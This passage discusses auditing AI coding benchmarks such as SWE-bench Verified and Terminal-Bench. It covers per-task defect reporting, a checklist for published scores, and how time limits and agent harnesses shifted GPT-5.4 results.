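*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every published score should come with the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, the precautions against leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that report scores on internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

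Neither of OpenAI's audits meets this standard, as Ganhotra points out, because the company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers can't remove the 82 defective tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculate the scores, or compare OpenAI's list with their own to estimate what both missed. The Terminal-Bench team did publish a task-by-task breakdown of its repairs. But published explanations of what the hidden tests require could end up in a model's training data. Builders can reduce that risk by putting the explanations in a password-protected file and publishing only the task numbers and types of defect.

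A report that lets readers judge the residual defect rate would include:

- the version of the benchmark and the date of the last audit
- how many tasks the auditors examined, and whether they chose them at random or because models had failed them
- how many reviewers had to object before a task counted as defective
- separate counts of false rejections and false acceptances
- an estimated rate for the whole benchmark, with an interval
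- the verdict on each task, and the models' scores with and without the defective ones
- the agent program, time limit and other resources used in the runs

The last item can matter as much as the defects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the agent program Codex than in Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, but the standard scores alone would suggest that it had made them much less capable.
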